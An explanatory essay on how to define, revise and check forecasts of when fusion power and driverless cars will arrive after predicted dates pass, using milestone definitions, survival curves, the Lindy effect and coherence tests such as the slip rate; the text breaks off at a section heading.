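# Revising arrival forecasts for fusion power and self-driving cars after missed dates

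## What was forecast for fusion and driverless cars, and when a forecast has missed

Fusion power is electricity from the reaction that heats the Sun, in which light atomic nuclei join to form heavier ones and release energy. A fully driverless car makes its journeys without a human driver. Researchers, companies and governments have many times predicted the year when one of these technologies would arrive, and most of those years passed without its arrival. These predictions are arrival forecasts, which are claims about when a technology will first meet a stated condition. An arrival forecast can give a single date or spread probabilities over many dates.

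A forecast misses when its date passes and the event has not occurred. This is often hard to check for fusion and self-driving cars, because people have used those terms for events that lie decades apart, and because some of the dates they gave were never anyone's best guess. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most intellectual work) raise the same two difficulties.

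### What has counted as the arrival of fusion

Atomic nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed, which requires extreme heat. Windridge (2018), in *Nuclear fusion*, gives a temperature of about 150 million °C for the usual fuel, a mix of the heavy hydrogen isotopes deuterium and tritium. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles that no solid wall can hold. A tokamak, the best-performing of the magnetic designs, confines a low-density plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field for a relatively long time. Laser machines instead crush a peppercorn-sized pellet to very high density for an instant. Both are subject to a condition that the physicist John Lawson worked out in the 1950s, which relates the fuel's density, its temperature and how long it keeps its heat to the energy gain, Q, the ratio of fusion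 energy out to heating energy in. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) uses this condition to compare past and present experiments.

The least demanding milestone that people have announced as fusion's arrival is first plasma, the first brief operation of a new machine, which need not involve any fusion energy. When Windridge wrote, the builders of ITER, an international tokamak in southern France, expected first plasma in 2025. ITER missed that date. In July 2026, Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) still listed ITER as under construction, and the project had by then rebuilt its schedule around a different first milestone.

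The next milestone is a Q above 1. The European tokamak JET reached 0.64 in 1997, which was still the record in 2018. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, later produced the first reaction that briefly gave out more energy than it consumed (Gibney, *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*, 2026). Portfolio's *Évtizedek óta ígérik* (2026) treats this December 2022 result as proof that controlled fusion is physically feasible. NIF was still the only machine to have passed this point in August 2026, according to Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026), a post for Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which hopes to be next.

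Whether a fusion experiment produces more energy than it takes in depends on which energy counts as input. Windridge reported in 2018 that NIF researchers had obtained twice as much fusion energy as the kinetic energy of the imploding fuel. That output was less than a thirtieth of what they needed for ignition, the point at which the reactions sustain themselves. The conference tutorial *Progress toward Fusion Energy Breakeven and Gain* explains that physicists therefore distinguish two gains: one compares the fusion energy with all the energy applied from outside, the other with the part that the fuel absorbs. If a forecast of "breakeven" doesn't specify which gain it means, the date it comes true can vary by years for the same machine, depending on the definition used.

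A plant with a Q just above 1 is also far from producing net electricity. Suppose, for illustration, that its heating system turns half of the electricity it draws into heat in the plasma, and its turbines turn 40% of the heat that comes out back into electricity. To heat the plasma with 100 megawatts, the plant draws 200. At Q = 1 the plasma gives off 200 megawatts of heat, 100 from fusion and the 100 that went in. The turbines make 80 megawatts of electricity from that heat, 120 less than the heating system draws. If the heating efficiency is *h* and the turbine efficiency is *e*, the plant covers its own heating only when Q reaches 1/(*he*) − 1, which is 4 in this example. The magnets, pumps and cooling need additional power. Wurzel (2026), in *Fusion Physics · Part 1*, therefore reserves the phrase "useful fusion energy system" for one that makes net electricity.

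A demonstration plant has to deliver such electricity to a grid, and a commercial plant also has to cover its costs. China plans a demonstration reactor as a step between ITER and commercial plants, according to ITER's *Fusion World*. To measure whether a future commercial plant would be viable, US researchers have proposed an economic counterpart to Q, according to Physics World's *Researchers propose economic Q metric for judging fusion power plant viability*. Labels are a poor guide to which step a project is aiming for. Under the European Commission's first fusion plan, two "pilot" facilities would be operating in the early 2030s, but they would test and validate technology for later power plants, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană pregătește terenul pentru accelerarea dezvoltării energiei prin fuziune*. The label "commercial pilot power plant", which Power Magazine's *Commonwealth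 Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* uses for CFS's planned ARC plant, covers two steps.

A speaker can also switch from one milestone to another mid-argument, as CFS's marketing chief, Joe Paluska, did at the CES trade show in 2026. Responding to the old line that fusion is always 30 years away, he said, "It's actually two years away," according to the Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026). He was referring to SPARC, the company's demonstration tokamak, which is due to be switched on in 2027. In Zawya's *Fusion could anchor future clean energy mix, says CFS CEO*, chief executive Bob Mumgaard said that SPARC should pass Q = 1 in 2027, which in his view shows commercial viability, and that ARC should join the grid in the early 2030s. The old line is about power stations, so the CFS date to compare with it is the one for ARC, because SPARC will not supply a grid.

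NDTV reported in *India's Big Ambition* that, as of November 2026, nobody had generated electricity from fusion. Fusion for Energy, the EU body that manages Europe's share of ITER, found in July that no device yet combined high fusion performance with the duration, repeatability and plant technology needed for practical power generation.

### What has counted as a driverless car

SAE International, an engineering association, defines the six commonly used levels of driving automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels classify the feature switched on at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip.

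| Level | SAE's name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who copes with a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The human | The human | No set limits |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The human, with help in steering or in speed | The human | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The human, who supervises while the system steers and controls speed | The human | Limited conditions |
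| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system | A human who must respond when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system | The system | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system | The system | Wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive |

Engineers call the "limited conditions" the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and places for which the maker built the feature. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives freeway traffic jams and a particular neighbourhood in good weather as examples. A level means very little to a forecaster without its domain. SAE International points out that Level 4 vehicles have run for decades as airport shuttles on enclosed courses. A forecast of "Level 4 by 2020" that specified no domain was therefore already true when it was made.

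A second problem with using levels to measure progress is that, according to SAE International, no set of tests can determine a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns it based on the feature's design. A prototype designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 when a test driver sits at the wheel, ready to intervene. A company can therefore truthfully report Level 4 cars on public roads years before any of them carries a passenger without a test driver.

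The term "self-driving" is even more ambiguous. SAE International advises against it because people use it for a car with no driver present, for a car whose occupant does none of the driving, and for a car whose system does any part of the driving, which would include adaptive cruise control. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has also disputed whether cars that get help from remote staff should be called self-driving. SAE International classifies such cars by what the remote person does, and places a feature at Level 3 if it sometimes relies on a remote human to take over after a failure.

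Forecasts of self-driving cars work better when they name events that an outsider can observe. In order, these are a test on public roads with a safety driver, a robotaxi service (hired cars with nobody in the driver's seat) in one district, robotaxi services in many cities, and a private car that drives anywhere. One can happen long before the next. In 2023 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was carrying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco, but at the end of 2022 no car above Level 2 was on sale in the United States, according to an article in The Conversation.

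By September 2026 Waymo had opened its service to the public in 14 cities, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, according to the regulator's figures in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The service still falls short of a car that could drive anywhere, because it operates only within set areas. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion of those areas in October.

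### What kind of statement the date was

Suppose the event is clear. The date may still have been any of several things, and its passing means something different in each case.

A best estimate is the forecaster's own view of what will happen. Connected Automated Driving's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) summarises a white paper forecasting that by 2035 robotaxis will operate in large numbers in 40 to 80 cities worldwide, and about 4% of new private cars will have Level 4 features. If robotaxis operate in only 25 cities at the end of 2035, the robotaxi forecast has missed. If a few operate in each of 60 cities, whether it has missed depends on what "large numbers" means, which should be defined now. A statement of remaining time, such as "30 years away", also counts as a best estimate if it comes with the year it was made.

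Target dates exist to organise work or to raise money. Helion Energy, a US fusion company, plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Helion will have missed that target if no fusion electricity has reached Microsoft by the end of 2028, or by the start of that year on a stricter reading. A manager may sensibly set a date that she gives a one in ten chance of meeting, because suppliers would all tend to take longer if the date were comfortable. A missed target therefore shows that work ran behind plan, but gives little evidence of what anyone believed. Fusion for Energy makes the same point about the many demonstration machines due in the 2030s and early 2040s, whose dates are often "targets rather than independently validated schedules".

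Outsiders often can't tell whether a predicted date is a target or an estimate. In 2016 John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most rides on its network by 2021. The prediction was specific enough to check, and it was wrong. By 2021 Lyft had sold its self-driving unit. It is much harder to tell whether Zimmer had given his real expectation. The Conversation cites an estimate that venture investors had put more than $100 billion into the technology by then, and executives seeking that sort of money have reasons to name an early year. Without knowing what Zimmer believed, we can't use the missed date to assess his judgement.

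By 2022 Zimmer had switched to a "no earlier than" forecast, saying that the technology would not replace drivers for at least a decade. Such a forecast fails if the event comes too soon. If human drivers are still at work after 2032, he will have been right, and it would be a mistake to count the forecast as a missed 2032 arrival date. On a loose reading of "replace", the forecast has already failed, because Waymo's rides in 2026 do work that human drivers would otherwise have done, but it stands on the more natural reading, that Lyft can do without its drivers.

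Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives a 50% chance that a fusion plant will supply a grid by 2040. If none does, the date has been missed, but the forecast has not been refuted, because it gave that outcome a 50% chance too. The same is true of a best estimate meant as a median, since half of such events should arrive after the estimated date. A miss would be much stronger evidence against a forecast of 95%. If someone makes twenty 50% forecasts on unrelated matters and none of the events arrives on time, the forecaster is very likely at fault, because the chance of that happening would be about one in a million if the probabilities were right. Twenty missed forecasts about fusion would be weaker evidence, because a single obstacle could prevent all twenty events.

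A date can also depend on a condition, most often funding. In November 2026 Ajit Kumar Mohanty, who chairs India's Atomic Energy Commission, announced a target of building a fusion pilot plant with 100 to 150 megawatts of net electricity by 2040 to 2042. Prabhat Ranjan, a fusion scientist who now runs a start-up, made the same years a conditional forecast when he told NDTV that the date "holds only if the project is sanctioned early" and if industry joins from the start. If the government approves the plant promptly and brings industry in, but there is still no net electricity at the end of 2042, Ranjan's forecast will have missed. If approval comes in 2036, his forecast lapses and counts as neither a hit nor a miss. Because "early" is vague, people could decide afterwards whether the condition was met. The US fusion plan of 1976 left less room for this because it tied separate dates to separate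 levels of funding.

All this suggests an order of work for someone whose forecast date has just passed. The first step is to define the event, including where it must happen and what evidence would settle whether it has, because two people with different machines in mind can't usefully argue about the rest. The second is to work out what the miss implies for later dates, which depends on how much probability the forecaster had put on the years now past. If the same person or project has moved the date before, the third step is to test the whole series of dates, since five misses in the same direction are rarely bad luck, though one may be. The search for a cause comes next. The new date comes last, because someone who picks it sooner has little to go on except the old date and a few added years.

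## How far a missed date should move the next forecast

A forecaster who named a single date can't tell how far to move it when it passes, because that depends on the probability she gave to all the other years. Suppose she gave fusion a 50% chance of supplying a grid within 20 years. Ten years pass with no such plant and no other relevant news, good or bad. She has still learned that the plant did not arrive in those ten years, when it could have. Her median, the year by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, may rightly stay where it was or move later by twenty years, depending on how she had spread her probability across the years.

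### Striking out the years that have passed

Let T be the unknown number of years until arrival. The survival probability S(t) is the chance that the event has still not happened t years after the forecast, that is, P(T > t). The term comes from the study of lifetimes, and what survives here is the wait. If t years have passed without the event, the chance of waiting at least s years more is

P(T > t + s | T > t) = S(t + s) / S(t)

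The forecaster removes the years that have passed and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add to 100% again. The proportions among the remaining years don't change, so if she thought year 30 twice as likely as year 35 at the start, she still does. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, likewise argues that for durations of every kind, knowing how long something has lasted rules out the shorter durations, and without further information the forecaster has only her original curve to go on. Her new median is the year in which S falls to half its present value.

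The hazard is the chance per year that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. It equals f(t)/S(t), where f(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t and S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. A constant hazard h gives S(t) = e^(−ht).

Now take three forecasters, all with a median of 20 years, and let ten years pass without the event.

The uniform forecaster is sure that the event will come within 40 years and thinks every year equally likely, so the probability that it hasn't happened by year t is S(t) = 1 − t/40. Her median is initially year 20. After ten years without the event, S is 0.75. It falls to half of that, 0.375, in year 25, so her median has moved five years later.

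The exponential forecaster assumes the same hazard every year, about 3.5%, so the probability that the event has not happened by year t is S(t) = 2^(−t/20). S is 0.71 after ten years and half that in year 30, so at year ten the median wait is still 20 years. It will still be 20 years in a century if the event hasn't happened and he has learned nothing else. A forecaster can therefore say "always 20 years away" and be coherent.

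For the long-tail forecaster, the probability that the technology has not arrived by year t is S(t) = 1/(1 + t/20). S is two thirds after ten years and falls to half of that, one third, in year 40. If the technology has not arrived by year ten, her median remaining wait has therefore grown from 20 years to 30.

| | Uniform | Exponential | Long tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | year 20 | year 20 | year 20 |
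| Median after 10 empty years | year 25 | year 30 | year 40 |
| Median after 20 empty years | year 30 | year 40 | year 60 |
| Chance of arrival by year 20, at the start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The same chance after 10 empty years | 33% | 29% | 25% |
| Hazard per year at the start | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Hazard per year after 10 empty years | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Hazard per year after 20 empty years | 5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

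All three lower their probability of arrival by year 20. Anyone who had given arrival some chance of happening in the decade that has now passed has to do this when there is no news, because less time remains for it to happen.

After ten years the three forecasters' medians differ by up to 15 years, but each forecaster gives a 3.2% to 3.4% chance of arrival in the coming year. Asking a forecaster about the near future therefore won't reveal which kind of curve she has. Asking at the outset for a second date, the year by which she is 90% sure of arrival, works better. The uniform forecaster would answer year 36, the exponential forecaster year 66 and the long-tail forecaster year 180.

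Many published forecasts give only one probability for one deadline. Assuming a constant hazard is then a reasonable stopgap. Under that assumption, the new chance of non-arrival by the deadline is the original chance raised to the power of the fraction of time left. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance of robotaxis in a certain city within ten years, and five years pass without any. The original chance of non-arrival was 0.2 and half the time remains, so the new chance is the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45. The chance of arrival by the deadline is now about 55%.

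None of these curves suits an event that cannot happen early. Suppose a forecaster gives equal probability to every year from 10 to 30 and none to earlier years. Her median is also year 20, and it is still year 20 after ten years without the event, because she never expected it that early. India's target of a pilot fusion plant by 2040 to 2042 is an example. If the plant is not producing electricity in 2030, that will be no reason to revise the forecast, since it needs a site and a building first. In those early years, progress reports on the construction will matter much more than the passing of time.

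### Why waiting can teach that a problem is hard

The long-tail curve follows from believing that the hazard is constant without knowing how large it is. Forecasters are often in that position, so the curve isn't an arbitrary choice.

Suppose a forecaster thinks two cases are equally likely: the problem is easy, with a median wait of 10 years, or it is hard, with a median wait of 40. The chance of ten years without success is 50% if the problem is easy and 84% if it is hard. After ten such years, she should raise her probability for the hard case from 50% to 63%. Her overall hazard then drops from 4.3% to 3.7% a year, although the hazard is constant in each case.

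*Survival Times and Probabilities*, a note on how long web services last, does the same with a continuous range of hazards. Let the hazard a have the probability density we^(−wa), so that its mean is 1/w. Each value of a gives its own exponential curve e^(−at). The average of all those curves, weighted by the density, is

S(t) = ∫ e^(−at) · we^(−wa) da = w/(w + t) = 1/(1 + t/w)

where a runs from zero to infinity. With w = 20 this is the long-tail forecaster's curve. After ten empty years her density for the hazard becomes 30e^(−30a), and its mean falls from one in 20 to one in 30. Her starting belief works exactly like 20 years of waiting that she had already done, to which the real years are added one for one.

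A missed date can make a problem look harder without changing the problem itself. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) attributes this change to what the observer knows, and gives the example of a radioactive sample of unknown half-life. Each day without a decay is evidence that the atoms are of a stable kind, though they are no more stable than they were on the first day.

The more unsure a forecaster is about the hazard, the further her median moves when nothing arrives. Suppose the long-tail forecaster keeps her 20-year median but starts with a narrower spread of hazards (twice the shape parameter, in the usual gamma family). Ten years without an arrival then move her median to about year 34 instead of year 40. If she were certain of the hazard, her median would move to year 30, the same as the exponential forecaster's.

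Ord shows that the long tail doesn't depend on the particular density either. If every hazard from zero up to some maximum K is equally likely, the averaged survival curve is (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which has the same kind of tail. But the tail does require hazards arbitrarily close to zero. If a forecaster is certain that the hazard exceeds some floor, her estimate of the remaining time eventually levels off, because it approaches the estimate implied by the lowest hazard she allows. If she instead takes seriously the possibility that the problem will remain unsolved for centuries, a long wait should move her forecast date much later.

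In a healthy field, the hazard may rise as researchers accumulate tools and results, which weakens the effect but does not necessarily remove it. Ord lets the hazard grow as a power of time, keeps its scale unknown, and still finds a long tail. For example, if the true hazard grows in proportion to the years worked, the median remaining time still grows by about 0.4 years for every year that passes. The effect vanishes when the hazard grows exponentially. That might describe a field whose resources multiply at a steady rate, but only if the chance of success grows with the resources.

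### The Lindy effect and its limits

The Lindy effect, which gives Ord's paper its title, is the statistical tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. The name comes from an anecdote about comedians and Lindy's Deli. For an overdue technology, the effect means that the longer it has been absent, the longer the remaining wait tends to be. In one narrow form of the effect, the median time remaining always equals the time elapsed. The long-tail forecaster's median remaining time is 20 years plus the years she has waited, so it comes close to the time elapsed after a long wait.

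Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, turn this into a rule for forecasters who know only that T years have passed without the event. The chance that the next t years will also pass without it is 1/(1 + t/T). The rule is meant to fix one by the mathematician Laplace, which gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the event happens on the next trial after n failures. The answer from Laplace's rule depends on the length of a trial. After a decade without an earthquake, it gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade if a trial is a decade and 52% if a trial is a year. The repaired rule gives 50% whatever the unit of time.

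If the count starts in 1956, the rule gives a 17% chance that a fusion plant will supply a grid by 2040 and an even chance that one will by 2096. I would treat those figures as the right estimate for someone who knows only that no plant has done so in seventy years, not as a forecast of fusion.

Caves explains why. He examined a rule with the same formula, which J. Richard Gott published in *Nature* in 1993, and concluded that it holds as a prediction only when the phenomenon has no identifiable time scale. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of a title by 2005. Assuming that all thirty clubs had equal chances each year gave 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. One title is weak evidence for either method, but the 26% estimate took into account the number of clubs, which Gott's rule ignores. Fusion also has time scales,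 such as the years it takes to build a tokamak, and a forecaster who knows them should use them.

Ord warns that the Lindy estimate can easily seem to work, because guesses that are too high as often as they are too low can still be wrong by decades. If someone guessed in each year of every person's life that their remaining lifespan equaled their current age, half the guesses would be too high and half too low. They would still be terrible guesses, giving babies a few months to live and the very old another lifetime.

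Early in a wait, the rule errs in the opposite direction and overestimates the chance of success. Two years into a research programme, it gives an even chance of success within two more. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that it is a poor guide when prior knowledge suggests a long wait and the observation period has been short. Davidson ran into this problem in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* when he applied Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence, counting from 1956, the year of the workshop that people usually take as the start of the field. The rule implied a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten.

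His remedy was to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/N. After n failed years the chance becomes 1/(N + n/v), where a smaller v means faster learning from failure. With v = 1 this is the long-tail forecaster's hazard, with N in place of her 20. Davidson's central value for N was 300, based on comparisons with other ambitious research goals. With v = 1, the 64 failed years up to 2020 then lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, a drop of less than a fifth. With N = 20, the same years would have lowered it from 1 in 20 to 1 in 84. Decades of failure should therefore lower the forecast much more for someone who expected quick success than for someone who always thought the task would take centuries.

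Davidson deliberately leaves out all evidence of how close researchers have come and how fast they are moving. His results are a starting point that forecasters should then adjust using this evidence, and he notes that some people will consider it the most important evidence.

### When the event may never happen

Fusion power might never supply a grid because cheaper sources always will, and a car that can drive anywhere might never be worth building. Forecasters can account for this by assigning some probability to the technology never arriving.

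If the uniform forecaster puts 10% on "never" and spreads the other 90% evenly over the 40 years, the chance of ten years without an arrival is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.775. "Never" guarantees such a decade, so its probability rises to 0.1/0.775, or about 13%. It reaches 18% after 20 years without an arrival and 31% after 30. In the last few years it passes 50%, and from then on she has no median arrival date.

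The chance of arrival in the coming year also rises, from 2.3% at the start to 2.9% after ten years and 6.9% after thirty. She becomes less confident that the event will ever happen, but more inclined to expect it soon if it does. Both can be true because the remaining probability is spread over fewer years.

People find it hard to revise probabilities as a search or wait goes on without success. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) told students that a letter was in a desk with 80% probability, equally likely to be in any of eight drawers, and asked for the chances after one, four and seven drawers had turned up empty. After seven, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 33%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%. Other questions were about waiting for a bus that might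 have stopped running for the night. None of the 61 students got a full set of numbers right, and only 12 saw that the overall chance falls while the chance for the next drawer or the next five minutes rises. In two thirds of the answers, students held one of the two chances constant.

Forecasters can revise too little or too much after a missed date. Suppose they give a technology a 90% chance of ever arriving, spread evenly over four decades, and the first decade passes without it. They revise too little if they keep saying 90% however many years pass. They revise too much if they subtract the lost decade's 22.5% and say 67.5%. The correct figure is 87%, which is the remaining 67.5% divided by the 77.5% of the original probability that the missed decade didn't rule out.

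Falk and colleagues found that a different wording helped. When they described the same desk as having ten drawers, two of them locked, a third of a new group of 54 answered correctly, though none of them then solved the bus problem. The same method works for dates. In the forecast above, each year has 2.25% of the probability, so the 10% for "never" is equivalent to about 4.4 extra years, which correspond to the locked drawers. After ten years without an arrival, 30 real years remain beside those 4.4, so the probability of "never" is 4.4 out of 34.4, or 13%.

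### When a miss should change whom to believe

So far each forecaster has kept her probability curve and removed the part before the missed date. She may also doubt that the curve was right, or have two advisers whose forecasts disagree. After a miss, she updates the odds of the first forecast against the second by multiplying them by the probability of non-arrival under the first, divided by its probability under the second.

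Suppose an engineer gave a 95% chance of arrival by year 20 and a sceptic gave 20%. A manager favours the engineer's forecast over the sceptic's by four to one, so her trust in him is 80%. Year 20 then passes without arrival. The engineer had given this outcome a 5% chance and the sceptic 80%, so the miss favours the sceptic by sixteen to one. The manager's odds are now four to one for the sceptic, and her trust in the engineer falls to 20%.

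If the engineer had said 50% instead of 95%, the ratio would have been 80 to 50, or 1.6 to one, and the manager's trust would have fallen only to 71%. A forecaster who gives even odds loses little trust after a miss. Because no rival can give non-arrival more than 100%, a miss can at most double the odds against a 50% forecast, but it can multiply the odds against a 95% forecast by twenty.

The three forecasters from the start of this section are an extreme case because they all gave a 50% chance of arrival by year 20. Missing that date therefore gives no reason to prefer one forecaster over another, even though their median arrival dates are now years 30, 40 and 60. Their records begin to differ later. The uniform forecaster had given a 12.5% chance that the technology would still not have arrived by year 35, while the long-tail forecaster had given 36%, nearly three times as high.

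The views that a technology will never arrive, or that it is hard to build, can be treated like any other competing forecasts. Davidson put between 10% and 20% on the view that AGI is impossible and updated the weights on all his models using the same ratio. The models that had given early success a high probability lost the most weight.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested how well people judge the strength of evidence by instinct. They gave 500 people a question with two equally likely answers and a single hint, and told them how reliable the hint was. People made too much of hints that were right less than 60% of the time, and treated the weakest as about twice as strong as they were. They made too little of hints that were right more than two thirds of the time. Overreaction gave way to underreaction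 at 64%, or odds of 1.8 to one.

Measured that way, the miss of a 50% forecast in the manager's case lies near the crossing point, so she would probably judge it about right. The miss of a 95% forecast is as strong as a hint that is right 94% of the time, or odds of about sixteen to one. The curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their results implies that people would treat those odds as about seven to one. The manager's trust in the engineer would then fall only to somewhat more than a third, instead of to a fifth. A single quiet year is a weak hint, so she would probably make too much of it. The experiment did not test how people judge missed dates, and I would not rely on the exact numbers. But Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in sports betting and in options on the US stock market, where prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it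 was close.

Forecasters may also know that a date will be missed before it passes. If a company announced two years ago that its plant would be late, the forecaster should have cut her probability for the original date then. When that date passes, she has almost no probability left to remove from it, and moving her forecast again would count the same delay twice.

### News of progress, and two shortcuts that go wrong

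In practice, something always happens in ten years, and Caves remarks that one can often improve a prediction by studying the thing as it develops. Good news raises the chance of arrival in each coming year, which moves the forecast date earlier, while years that pass without arrival move it later. These effects can cancel, so a forecaster who still says "year 20" after ten years may have weighed both correctly.

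Keeping the date at year 20 takes a good deal of news, however. The median wait must now be 10 years. Without news, a decade with no arrival would have left it at 15 years for the uniform forecaster, 20 for the exponential forecaster and 30 for the long-tail forecaster. The news must therefore have cut the wait by a third, a half or two thirds, respectively, and it is fair to ask each forecaster which event did that.

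It also has to be something the forecaster did not already expect. Suppose the uniform forecaster had given a certain milestone an 80% chance of being passed in the first decade, even if the technology itself did not arrive, and the milestone was then passed. Without that information, her chance of arrival by year 20 would be 33%, which is an average over the worlds with the milestone and those without it. Even if arrival by year 20 were impossible without the milestone, passing it could raise her figure only to 0.33/0.8, or about 42%. To get back to 50%, she needs a milestone that she had given at most a two-thirds chance.

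The December 2022 result at the National Ignition Facility is an example. Someone who thought in 2018 that such a result was unlikely within five years had reason to move her fusion forecast earlier, while someone who had confidently expected it had very little reason to do so. For both, the size of the change depends on how much we can learn about power stations from a laser shot.

A forecaster who keeps the same date without such news is raising her hazard every year without noticing. Suppose the exponential forecaster keeps her date at year 20. This implies a hazard of 3.5% a year at the start, 7% in year 10, and 14% in year 15. By year 19 she is giving even odds for the next twelve months, although nothing has happened to make success more likely. When year 20 passes, she has to make all the revisions she should have made earlier at once, and onlookers may think she is responding to a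 new setback.

The other shortcut is to add the elapsed years to the old date. This is exactly right for the exponential forecaster. It would also move the other two forecasters to year 30, but the uniform forecaster's probabilities imply year 25 and the long-tail forecaster's imply year 40. The shortcut therefore suits someone who knew the hazard from the beginning, has learned nothing about it from the wait, and has seen no progress that would raise it. Those are strong assumptions for fusion or driverless cars. If the event had a constant hazard with a 20-year median, there was only a one in eight chance that sixty years would pass without it, so a forecaster who has added the elapsed years for that long should at least have begun to wonder whether the hazard was ever so high.

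## How to test a series of revised dates for coherence

A series of revised dates is coherent if each new forecast follows, by the rules of probability, from the forecaster's earlier probabilities and the evidence since. Coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong, and a forecaster can be right by luck without being coherent. Some tests of coherence need only two dates, while others need stated probabilities for many events but can prove more.

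### The slip rate

The slip rate is the number of years a forecast date moves later, divided by the number of years between the two forecasts. Suppose a company said in 2015 that its plant would open in 2025, and in 2020 that it would open in 2029. The date moved four years later over five years, so the slip rate is 0.8. A rate of 0 means the date did not change. A rate of 1 means the remaining time stayed the same, as in "always 30 years away", and a rate above 1 means it grew. A negative rate means the date moved earlier.

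Each year the remaining time shrinks by one year minus the slip rate. If the company's rate stayed at 0.8, the nine years left in 2020 would shrink by 0.2 years annually and run out in 2065. At a rate of 0.5, they would run out in 2038. Few people would adopt either year as a forecast, but the calculation shows that a rate of 0.8 is much closer to making no progress towards the arrival date than to keeping to schedule.

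Both dates must refer to the same event and be the same kind of statement. If the first was a target and the second a median, the rate mostly reflects the change in the type of statement. Short gaps between forecasts also make the rate erratic. For example, a two-year delay announced six months after the last forecast gives a rate of 4. Comparing the first and last forecasts in a long series avoids this problem, but the result then depends heavily on where the series starts. Starting with a famously early predicted date gives a high rate, so trying several starting years is worthwhile.

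No slip rate is incoherent in itself. The uniform, exponential and long-tail forecasters, who learned nothing in ten years except that the event had not happened, have slip rates of 0.5, 1 and 2, and much higher rates are possible. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of arrival in the first decade, 10% in the second and 20% in the fifty years after that. Her median is year 20. If the first decade passes without arrival, 60% of her original probability remains, and half of that lies beyond year 70. Her median is now year 70, so her slip rate is 5, even though she has revised her forecast correctly. Moving a median earlier does require news, because ruling out early years can only leave the median where it was or push it later.

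In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) developed tests of coherence that work without knowing what evidence a person saw. In the 2019 working paper, they also proved that such tests are impossible for a single series of expected values with no further information. Suppose a person's expected value for a quantity swings between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. If the quantity can only turn out to be 0 or 1, a coherent person would almost never do this. If it could turn out to be ten billion in either direction, a tiny chance of an extreme result can balance each swing, and a coherent person can be nearly certain to produce the whole series. Arrival dates have the same problem, since a technology might come next year or in a thousand years. A high slip rate is therefore a good reason to ask a forecaster for probabilities, but it doesn't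 prove that her revisions are incoherent.

### The forecaster's own earlier curve

Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gave a fusion plant a 30% chance of supplying a grid by 2030, 60% by 2040 and 80% by 2050. If 2030 arrives without a plant and nothing else has happened to change her forecast, ruling out the first decade and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives 43% by 2040 and 71% by 2050. If she spread her probability evenly within each decade, her median moves from about 2037 to about 2043. Announcing 2043 would therefore be consistent with her 2020 forecast.

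If she says 25% for 2040 instead of 43%, she needs another reason. Her odds of a plant by then have fallen from 3:4 to 1:3. To be coherent, she needs news that was 2.25 times as likely if no plant is coming by 2040 as if one is. She may have such news, for example that a large project was cancelled. She may also have stopped trusting her old curve, which is legitimate but should make her less sure of the new one too.

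*A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (2025) describes an extreme case in which all of an agent's possible dates for a payoff have passed, leaving "never" with all the probability. A forecaster who was certain that fusion would arrive by 2020 or never can't coherently move the date to 2035 without admitting that she was wrong to rule out later years.

Most forecasters have never published a probability curve, and one they reconstruct from memory after a miss is of little use. A conditional forecast written in advance serves much the same purpose. For example, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of a fusion plant by 2030 and 60% by 2040 might add, "If there is no plant by 2030, I will give 43% for 2040." An analyst can check this forecast on the day it is made, because 30% plus 43% of the remaining 70% should come to about 60%.

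A forecaster's conditional prediction of her own 2030 estimate averages over all the other news, good and bad, that might come by then. A single departure from it, even a large one, proves little. If she makes many such predictions on different subjects and nearly always ends up more pessimistic than she predicted, she has been expecting too much good news.

### Drift in the probability of a fixed date

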